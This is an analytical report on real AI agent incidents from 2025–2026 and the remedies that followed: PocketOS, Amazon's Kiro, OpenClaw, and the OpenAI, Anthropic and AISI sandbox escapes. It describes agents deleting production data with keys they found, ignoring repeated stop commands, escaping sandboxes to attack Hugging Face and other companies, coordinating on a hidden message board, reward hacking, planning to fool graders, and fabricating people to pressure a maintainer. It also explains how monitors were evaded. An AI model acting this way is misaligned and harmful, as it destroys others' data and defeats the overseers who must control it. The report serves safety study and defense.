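PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test copy of the service when it ran into a login credential that didn't match. It found another credential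 in an unrelated file and used it to tell Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent's instructions prohibited guessing, as well as "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for one (git is a program that tracks a project's version history). Deleting a hosted volume isn't a git command, so the agent would have had to extend the rule beyond its wording.

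Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and most of his demands are for built-in limits. He wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, keys restricted by action as well as by place, and backups stored away from the data they protect. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission key. Cooper also acknowledged that the agent had used an old route into Railway's systems that didn't delay deletions.

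Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, conceded more in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but that deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. Crane had written that all of Railway's keys had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, but admitted that the easiest choice produced the broadest key and promised another look at the screen where customers create them. The narrower keys mostly limit where a program can act, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there.

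On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer lost a volume and asked for help in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's release note, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), attributes the change to the later case, in which an agent deleted a production database. Crane's post had by then drawn millions of views. Cooper says that improvements were already in development, so the publicity may only have sped them up. Still, Railway already had the safeguard in its dashboard and had not extended it to the API.

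Delayed deletion works no matter who gives the command or what they think they are deleting. It suited this case well, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It wouldn't help a customer who noticed after three days, and it doesn't stop an agent from using a broad key to do something else. An agent can also use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the predefined tools on Railway's newer connection for agents make it impossible for one to "go rogue".

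PocketOS got its data back, and Cooper says the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. But for more than a day Crane had only a three-month-old backup, and he spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

### Amazon and the agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

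Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also told The Decoder (*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*) that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users configure which actions it can take. The Financial Times' sources said that Amazon's staff treated such tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that nobody had to give the second approval such changes normally require.

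These accounts are compatible. A role with too much access is missing a limit, and it's dangerous whether a person or an agent holds it, though "user error" makes the outage sound like one person's lapse. The remedies Amazon named, however, were staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Training is a rule, and peer review is either a rule or, if the system enforces it, an approval step. Amazon mentions "numerous safeguards" without describing them, but they presumably included correcting the role.

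Amazon responded similarly in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also said its systems had let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. The specific change it described was updated guidance for staff, and it denied press reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. In both cases, Amazon described a cause that sounds architectural and a remedy that consisted at least partly of rules. It may also have made technical repairs that it did not announce.

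As GeekWire points out, Amazon also sells Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame an engineer's permissions instead of the agent. The number of incidents is also disputed. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

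### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that runs agents on the user's own computer. In February 2026 she asked her agent to review her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that its size had triggered compaction, the summarizing of older material in a long session, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

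The agent began deleting emails. Yue told it to stop three times within three minutes, the last time in capital letters, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". That seems too harsh, since a sensible company policy would require trying an agent on a test inbox first. The trial couldn't reveal a failure that depended on the size of the inbox. Her explanation is plausible and matches the experiments in which agents broke rules after a summary omitted those rules, but she wasn't certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could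 find and thought she might have missed one.

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. At best, such a promise is one more instruction that could be lost in the next summary. An email key without permission to delete would have protected the inbox, and so would a stop button that worked through the harness without involving the model. OpenClaw's changelog from the following days includes new limits. For example, resetting the program no longer deletes the agent's workspace unless the user specifically asks for that, though this change wouldn't have protected anyone's email.

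### Blame and repair

| Case | Who or what got the blame | Publicly described change | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Cooper blamed the customer's agent and its key | 48-hour delay before Railway deletes data or backups | Built-in limit that makes the action reversible |
| Amazon cloud outage | Amazon blamed the engineer's access settings | Peer review, training and unnamed safeguards | Mostly rules, possibly with an approval step |
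| OpenClaw | Yue blamed herself and the lost instruction | The agent's promise | An instruction at best |

The companies tended to blame something other than the product they were selling, as did one commentator, the software company ServiceNow. In *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, it interviewed Crane, concluded that "the architecture, not the AI model" was at fault, and recommended its own product for controlling agents. Crane was a customer of both companies he accused, and his own firm had left a powerful key in a file the agent could read. Leveson's warning that an explanation may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident applies to all of them.

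Railway's and Yue's repairs depended on what each could change. Railway couldn't retrain Claude or clean up its customers' files, but it could delay deletions for every customer. Yue could have changed her own agent's permissions, but she couldn't add a working stop button to everyone else's OpenClaw. A remedy is therefore weak evidence of what caused a failure, and better evidence of who was under pressure to act.

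### The agent's part and the environment's

Bouke's model, which earlier explained why an option to stop can matter so much, also separates the agent's contribution to a failure from the environment's. On each attempt at a task, let *a* be the probability that the agent tries something outside its permitted scope, and *b* the probability that such an attempt takes effect. The probability of an out-of-scope effect on that attempt is

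*e* = *a* × *b*

In the PocketOS case, the agent's decision to use a key it had found falls under *a*, and what the key allowed it to do falls under *b*. Training and instructions mainly lower *a*, while sandboxes and narrower keys mainly lower *b*.

An attempt can also end the run by completing the task, with probability *s*, or by stopping safely, with probability *g*. If neither of these happens and nothing goes out of scope, the agent tries again. Let *h* = *e* + *s* + *g* be the probability that an attempt ends the run in any of the three ways. When these probabilities stay constant, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within *K* attempts is

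F(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

The first factor is the share of endings that are out of scope, and the second is the chance that the run has ended by then.

Suppose an agent tries something out of scope on 4% of attempts and the environment lets a quarter of those through, so that *e* = 0.01. If *s* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.02, then *h* = 0.08. Over 50 attempts, the chance of an out-of-scope effect is 0.125 × (1 − 0.92⁵⁰), or about 12.3%. The table shows what happens when one thing changes. In its last column, the agent can't complete the task within the rules, so *s* is zero.

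| Change | Task that can be done | Task that can't be done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 26.1% |
| Halve what the environment lets through | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Double the rate of safe stopping | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Allow ten attempts instead of 50 | 7.1% | 8.8% |

Halving *a* would have exactly the same effect as halving *b*, so the choice between training and limits depends on which of the two a company can halve more cheaply and reliably. Safe stopping matters more when the task is impossible, because most runs no longer end in completion. The cap on attempts gives excellent results in both columns, but it also makes the agent less likely to complete feasible tasks, which the table doesn't show. With these numbers, the agent completes a feasible task in about 62% of runs with 50 attempts and only 35% with ten.

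Impossible tasks also seem to matter in practice. Using figures OpenAI published about one of its test incidents, Bouke calculates that tasks no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the agents' unsanctioned message board.

Bouke warns that *a* and *b* are not independent. How often an agent tries something out of scope depends on its tools and on the result of its last attempt, and whether an attempt succeeds depends on the route the agent chooses. If a company halves *b* but the agent responds to the extra refusals by trying forbidden routes twice as often, *e* returns to 0.01 and the 50-attempt risk to 12.3%. The dependence can also help, because removing a deletion tool may stop the agent from attempting deletions at all, which would lower both factors.

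Some experiments have measured the two factors together. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke cites, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs, but they took effect in only 41%. A count of completed violations would have missed half the runs in which the agent tried. In a study by Davidovich and colleagues, a strict policy blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials. The block held, but many agents didn't stop early after the refusal, and their runs ended in timeouts or wrong solutions.

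Yue's inbox shows the weakness of assuming constant probabilities. Her agent behaved well for weeks, and then *a* presumably rose sharply when the instruction disappeared, so an estimate from the test inbox would have been far too low. Bouke's general formula allows the probabilities to change from one attempt to the next, but using it requires measuring them at each step. The model also counts effects without weighing their severity. Railway's 48-hour delay barely changes the probability of a wrongful deletion but greatly reduces the loss, and a car rental company cares mainly about the loss.

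A 12.3% failure rate is a bigger concern for a company with many agents. If ten agents each run such a task and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one goes out of scope is about 73%.

### Twenty-two incidents, one of them in deployment

Bouke used the same categories to audit 22 incidents that became public between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment allowed the out-of-scope effect. In 13, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five reports didn't mention stopping. In the other four, one agent stopped once it recognized that its target was real, one stopped only after it had done damage, one tried to stop but found the stop command broken, and one reported its concerns to outsiders without permission.

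The comparison of 20 to 13 doesn't support architecture, because both figures come from published incidents. When a limit holds, there is normally no incident to report, so nearly every published report will describe an environment whose limits failed. The two exceptions were experiments whose designers had kept every effect inside the sandbox. The figure of 13 has the same problem, because an agent that stops in time is rarely reported either.

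The 20 cases show that somebody could have blocked the effect. In 19 of the 22, the environment had an open network connection that it wasn't supposed to have, alone or together with another weakness such as an exposed key. This helps an engineer decide what to check first, but a manager can't tell from it whether an hour spent on the network would prevent more harm than an hour spent training the model to stop.

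The audit also covers very few deployed agents. Twelve incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments from which agents reached public services. The only case from ordinary use is the Replit deletion. Bouke counted only incidents reported by the developer, an evaluator or a public body, which favors AI companies' own disclosures over a customer's complaint on social media. None of the three cases above is in the audit.

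The labels should also be treated with some caution. When a second reader classified the same 22 incidents without seeing the first reader's answers, the two readers agreed on safe stopping in 77% of cases, but on whether the task was possible in only 55%. Most disagreements about feasibility came from reports that didn't address it, where one reader inferred an answer and the other marked it as unknown. Nine reports ended up in the unknown group.

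### Catalogs without denominators

The Agent Incident Registry is much larger. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate incidents from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. How an event became public almost determines whether it involved real harm.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
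| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that somebody reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but this percentage depends mostly on how many security researchers publish their findings. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 came from a single security website, and none of those 75 involved real harm. If Kumar and colleagues had excluded that website, the share of these records involving real harm would have been 31% instead of 24%.

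The registry also provides only weak evidence that approval steps reduce harm. In those 336 records, agents that needed approval for important actions did real harm in 8% of cases, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. But only 25 of the records involve agents that needed approval, and 23 of these are reported flaws or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalog and gave every group the same mix of disclosure types, the figures became 41% and 45%, and even these depend on a handful of cases.

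Incident counts can also mislead anyone comparing companies when the total number of agent runs is unknown. Suppose one company reports three deleted databases and another reports one. If the first company's agents completed a million runs and the second's completed 10,000, the second has a failure rate about 33 times higher. Safeguards are just as hard to compare, because the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed for 390 of the registry's 487 records, and the agent's tool access is unknown for all 487.

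Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest in how they chose and labeled cases, because their employer sells security products for agents. Their conclusions are still modest, recommending the registry for finding mechanisms that a test should cover and rejecting its use for ranking vendors. Aviation has a precedent in NASA's voluntary reporting system, whose reports can't establish how often a problem occurs.

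### METR's 44 incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a narrower collection by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents appear to have knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond its task. METR took 18 of the cases from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and AI companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

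Twenty-five incidents combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That is encouraging for a company with good logs, but an agent that erased such evidence would be much less likely to appear in this kind of collection. METR also says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private. A later case weakens this reassurance further. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face found agents altering their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

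Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, so the counts do not show how often each company's agents misbehave. If customers or regulators punished companies for high counts in a collection like this one, the easiest way for a company to lower its count would be to disclose less in its system cards.

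Amazon's case shows how an incident's cause can drop out of a company's internal record. Before the March meeting about its retail outages, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), which relied on the Financial Times' reading of both versions. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools, so the deletion may have corrected a mistake, but an outsider can't tell. Anyone who later counted AI incidents from the final document would have missed whatever the first version described.

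### Which safeguards companies have

Incident reports can't show how common a safeguard is, because they mostly describe cases where one was missing. Studies of software and its builders provide better evidence, but the public code that Wei reviewed doesn't show how a company configures it. The interviews by Lyu and colleagues also suggest that builders who favor strict limits may still leave them out.

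For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor their own agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behavior at these companies, but its quality varied, and agents could in principle disable or fool it. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tested its monitors by acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher got past them with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks that current models, which reason in text that a monitor can read, would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

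This is better evidence than a questionnaire because METR tested a safeguard instead of asking whether it existed. But it covers four of the best-funded AI developers, and the findings may not apply to small firms, which may depend almost entirely on their suppliers' default settings, as PocketOS did.

It is also hard for customers to find out what went wrong. Hua and colleagues point out that when an agent does damage, the provider often holds the logs, so the customer has to get the evidence from the company they are making a claim against. In the 2025 business terms they examined, OpenAI and Anthropic capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Lemkin got a refund from Replit because its chief executive chose to offer one.

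Bouke proposes that every incident report state whether the agent could have completed the task within its permitted scope, whether it had a way to stop and used it, what allowed the action, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was discovered and became public. Of the 22 reports in the audit, only one showed whether the agent had a way to stop, because that mechanism had failed. If a company logged each attempt, including blocked actions, it could estimate *a* and *b* separately and see whether a new restriction had lowered the risk or only led the agent to try another route.

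Hua and colleagues built a system that would make such logs harder to alter and give providers a reason to keep them. A provider makes specific promises, such as never to delete anything without permission, and sets money aside. The harness records each tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so any later change can be detected. If a user files a claim and the provider can't produce a matching record within three days, the user gets paid.

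Across three sets of benchmark tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the harness recorded the user's permission only in ordinary conversation, where a program couldn't check it. When the researchers changed the harness to record permissions and other security-relevant details as separate data, detection rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%. The system has not yet been used to settle a real customer's loss, and it depends on the provider installing the recording software honestly.

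## What AI developers found when their agents left test environments

In the first seven months of 2026, agents acted against real organizations on the internet while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing them. All three investigated, and their published accounts describe staff decisions and training problems that incident catalogs rarely record. The tests are also useful to compare because OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, Anthropic wrongly thought a partner had blocked its agents' access, and AISI had deliberately given its agents access.

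### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models can exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have hidden the models' full ability. In July 2026, agents exploited flaws in a service inside the test environment, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

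According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. METR reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The finer details should be treated with some caution because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and copies of that model had taken part.

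OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table separates what the system allowed from what the staff knew and decided.

| Date (2026) | Architecture | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Many sandboxes use the same credentials for a shared package service, which supplies software to agents. Agents in training leave one another messages there and find indirect routes to the internet. | Around May 26, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access. |
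| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the package service. | A monitoring tool raises an alert on June 27. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop. |
| July 4–7 | The agents' traffic brings the service down. OpenAI rebuilds it, removes the shared credentials and blocks the flaw it has found. | OpenAI opens a security incident on July 5. The leaders in charge don't know about the message board or grasp its significance. Evaluations resume on July 7. |
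| July 8–13 | Agents find another indirect route to the internet, set up a new message board and attack Hugging Face. | OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning aren't running on these evaluations, and it doesn't detect the attack. |
| July 16–20 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. | Hugging Face discloses a break-in on July 16. An alert on July 19 leads OpenAI to stop the runs, and it connects them to the break-in the next day. |

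Agents often need to install software, and OpenAI ran the package service as a safety measure so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public software sites directly. But the service could reach the internet, and many sandboxes could reach the service, so it connected agents to one another and to outside systems. Perrow warned about this kind of added safeguard. The service also undermined the other layers, because a sandbox and a network filter offer little protection if both make an exception for it. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from these sandboxes.

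Fifty-four days passed between the OpenAI staff's first sighting, around May 26, and the detection on July 19. By July 5 at least two groups of employees had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the outage thought the problem was a compromised service. They repaired the service within two days and restarted the tests. Agents were online again early on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that METR examined. If the leaders had known that agents had spent six weeks finding and sharing ways out, they would have had good reason to expect another attempt.

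Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although the company's technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. The evidence about organizational failures therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, though Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

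### What training had rewarded

OpenAI says training partly explains why so many agents kept looking for a way out of their test environments. In training, a model tries tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the score. If cheating raises the score, the model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model, especially when a tool they needed was missing or broken. Agents had also practiced working together through an official tool, and some later left messages in places OpenAI hadn't intended for communication.

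A trend within a training run doesn't prove that the rewards caused the July attack, but an experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a Claude model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then testing it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reports that this model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including the one it was based on, never did. All of them had the same access, so the difference came from training. Anthropic deliberately made the simulated flaws easy to exploit, so the test measured willingness to attack rather than skill.

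The choice of tasks made the problem worse. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the required flaw. OpenAI gave agents these tasks with budgets that let some agents run for days, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board. ImpossibleBench had already shown that models cheat much less when the harness gives them a way to stop and flag an impossible task. OpenAI now lists the lack of such an option among the causes.

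METR says the agents' prompts told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. In their written reasoning, they then assumed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them for using the wrong method. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool that grader, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader never checked the method, so they could have submitted the flag and stopped. The warning didn't keep the agents to the permitted method, and it gave them a reason to hide the one they had used.

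More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and left the board. Another agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems fell outside its task, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In its reasoning, the hesitant agent treated that message as authorization. An approval step provides no protection if another agent can supply the approval.

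### A test that changed the words and the limits together

OpenAI's customers use its models under different conditions, because its products add a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of every session) and a harness with its own tools and restrictions. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product, could reduce this behavior to less than 1% of the baseline. Elsewhere, OpenAI attributes a similar drop to ChatGPT's harness and prompt.

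OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness at the same time, so its results don't show how much each contributed to this very large effect, though supporters of either diagnosis might want to claim it. Separating the two contributions would take four conditions, and OpenAI has described the results of two.

| | Research harness | Production harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Short, generic prompt** | Baseline | No result given |
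| **Production prompt** | No result given | Less than 1% of baseline |

OpenAI says that Codex's prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, so the wording probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much. Testing the production prompt alone would help separate its effect from the harness's. If the rate fell to 2% of the baseline, the wording would account for most of the reduction, but if it fell only to 80%, the harness would account for most of it, or the two might work only in combination.

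If a reduction to 1% had lowered the number of attackers in proportion, there would still have been seven agents to contain, instead of 700. They would have achieved much less, since METR found that the group reached milestones its members probably couldn't have reached alone. But a single agent found and posted the exposed credentials that got the attack started.

OpenAI also can't switch on all its production safeguards during such tests, because the filters would block the hacking it wants to measure. Without those filters, a developer has to rely more on the sandbox, monitoring and staff who are ready to stop the run.

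### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI announced remedies of every type.

| Type of remedy | What OpenAI changed or began to change |
|---|---|
| Built-in limits | Stronger sandboxes for risky code, two separate layers of network isolation, and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs beyond a controlled store of web content |
| Monitoring | Automatic review of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation |
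| Organizational rules | Clearer criteria for raising an alarm, named teams that must respond, and decisions about who can stop a run or approve its restart |
| Training | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and practice in distrusting unauthorized instructions from other agents |

Under one of the new rules, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone now has to make a case for continuing the activity, rather than for stopping it as they had to on June 27. The rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a decision by staff. The responders on June 27 had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as severe.

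The rule still depends on people following it, even in the middle of the night with an expensive experiment at stake. OpenAI is building software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. This would build part of the rule into the system.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It improved the monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack. OpenAI had also already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so a better monitor would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

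The most expensive response had to come from management rather than from access controls. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. All three happened in exercises built by a partner, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

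Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded the target was real. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

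Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The evidence supported much of this. The connection was open, so the agents didn't need to escape, and each company could have found the problem with a short connectivity test before each run. In late August, Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

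Anthropic then asked its testing partners to run cybersecurity evaluations in hardened sandboxes that connect only to the model unless the test requires more. It asked them to verify these limits before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

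One of the easiest changes is to the wording of prompts. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The statement that Claude had no access became false when the sandbox failed, and it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. The recommended wording is an instruction, so it still applies if the agent finds a working connection.

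### The September revision

On September 9 Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed its diagnosis. The company had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic now saw two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier account of what Claude had believed, because that account had relied too much on what Claude wrote in its reasoning.

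The new diagnosis draws partly on resampling. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change some of the evidence in front of it and see whether it acts differently. The three models responded in different ways:

- Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the signs of a real network were clearer, but it mostly continued anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize a real system.
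- Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- The research model had seemed the best behaved because it stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 might have generated a reason to disregard it. In July, Anthropic cited the research model's stopping as a reason for cautious optimism, but the stop now looks mostly like luck.

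Although the September assessment changes the explanation of the incidents, the quickest way to prevent them is still to keep the machines offline, as intended. Anthropic still believes that this would have prevented all of them. But the models' faults matter when an agent needs a connection to do its job. Anthropic also tested its models on simulated programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that removing flawed tasks from training caused the improvement, but it hasn't confirmed this.

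The first diagnosis was that a partner's network settings were at fault, which was the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells models. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering diagnosis six weeks later. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### When a monitor reads the agent's reasoning

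Anthropic also checked whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The table shows the share of each model's actions that two of those safeguards would have blocked or flagged.

| Model in the incident | Claude Code's automatic check | Monitor that reviews records afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
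| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm |

The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This supports the design of Claude Code's check, which excludes the agent's explanations. In the research model's case, though, it was the reasoning that revealed the attack. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when their results differ.

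Claude Code's check did badly on the research model, probably because its instructions allowed hacking exercises and the attack looked like one. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a refusal, and the check blocked that too.

### October's findings

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, from evaluations and employees' use of Claude. In the four groups of cases it lists, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents.

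Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is elimination in the hierarchy of controls, and it doesn't depend on how Claude reasons. But it applies only to evaluations. Employees who use Claude for research or programming often need it to read the web, so Anthropic has to depend on narrower limits for that work, such as the web-reading tool that Claude had bypassed.

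### A British test with the internet switched on

AISI, a UK government body, tests what advanced models can do before they reach the public. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have had it. The developers' filters against hacking were off.

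In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

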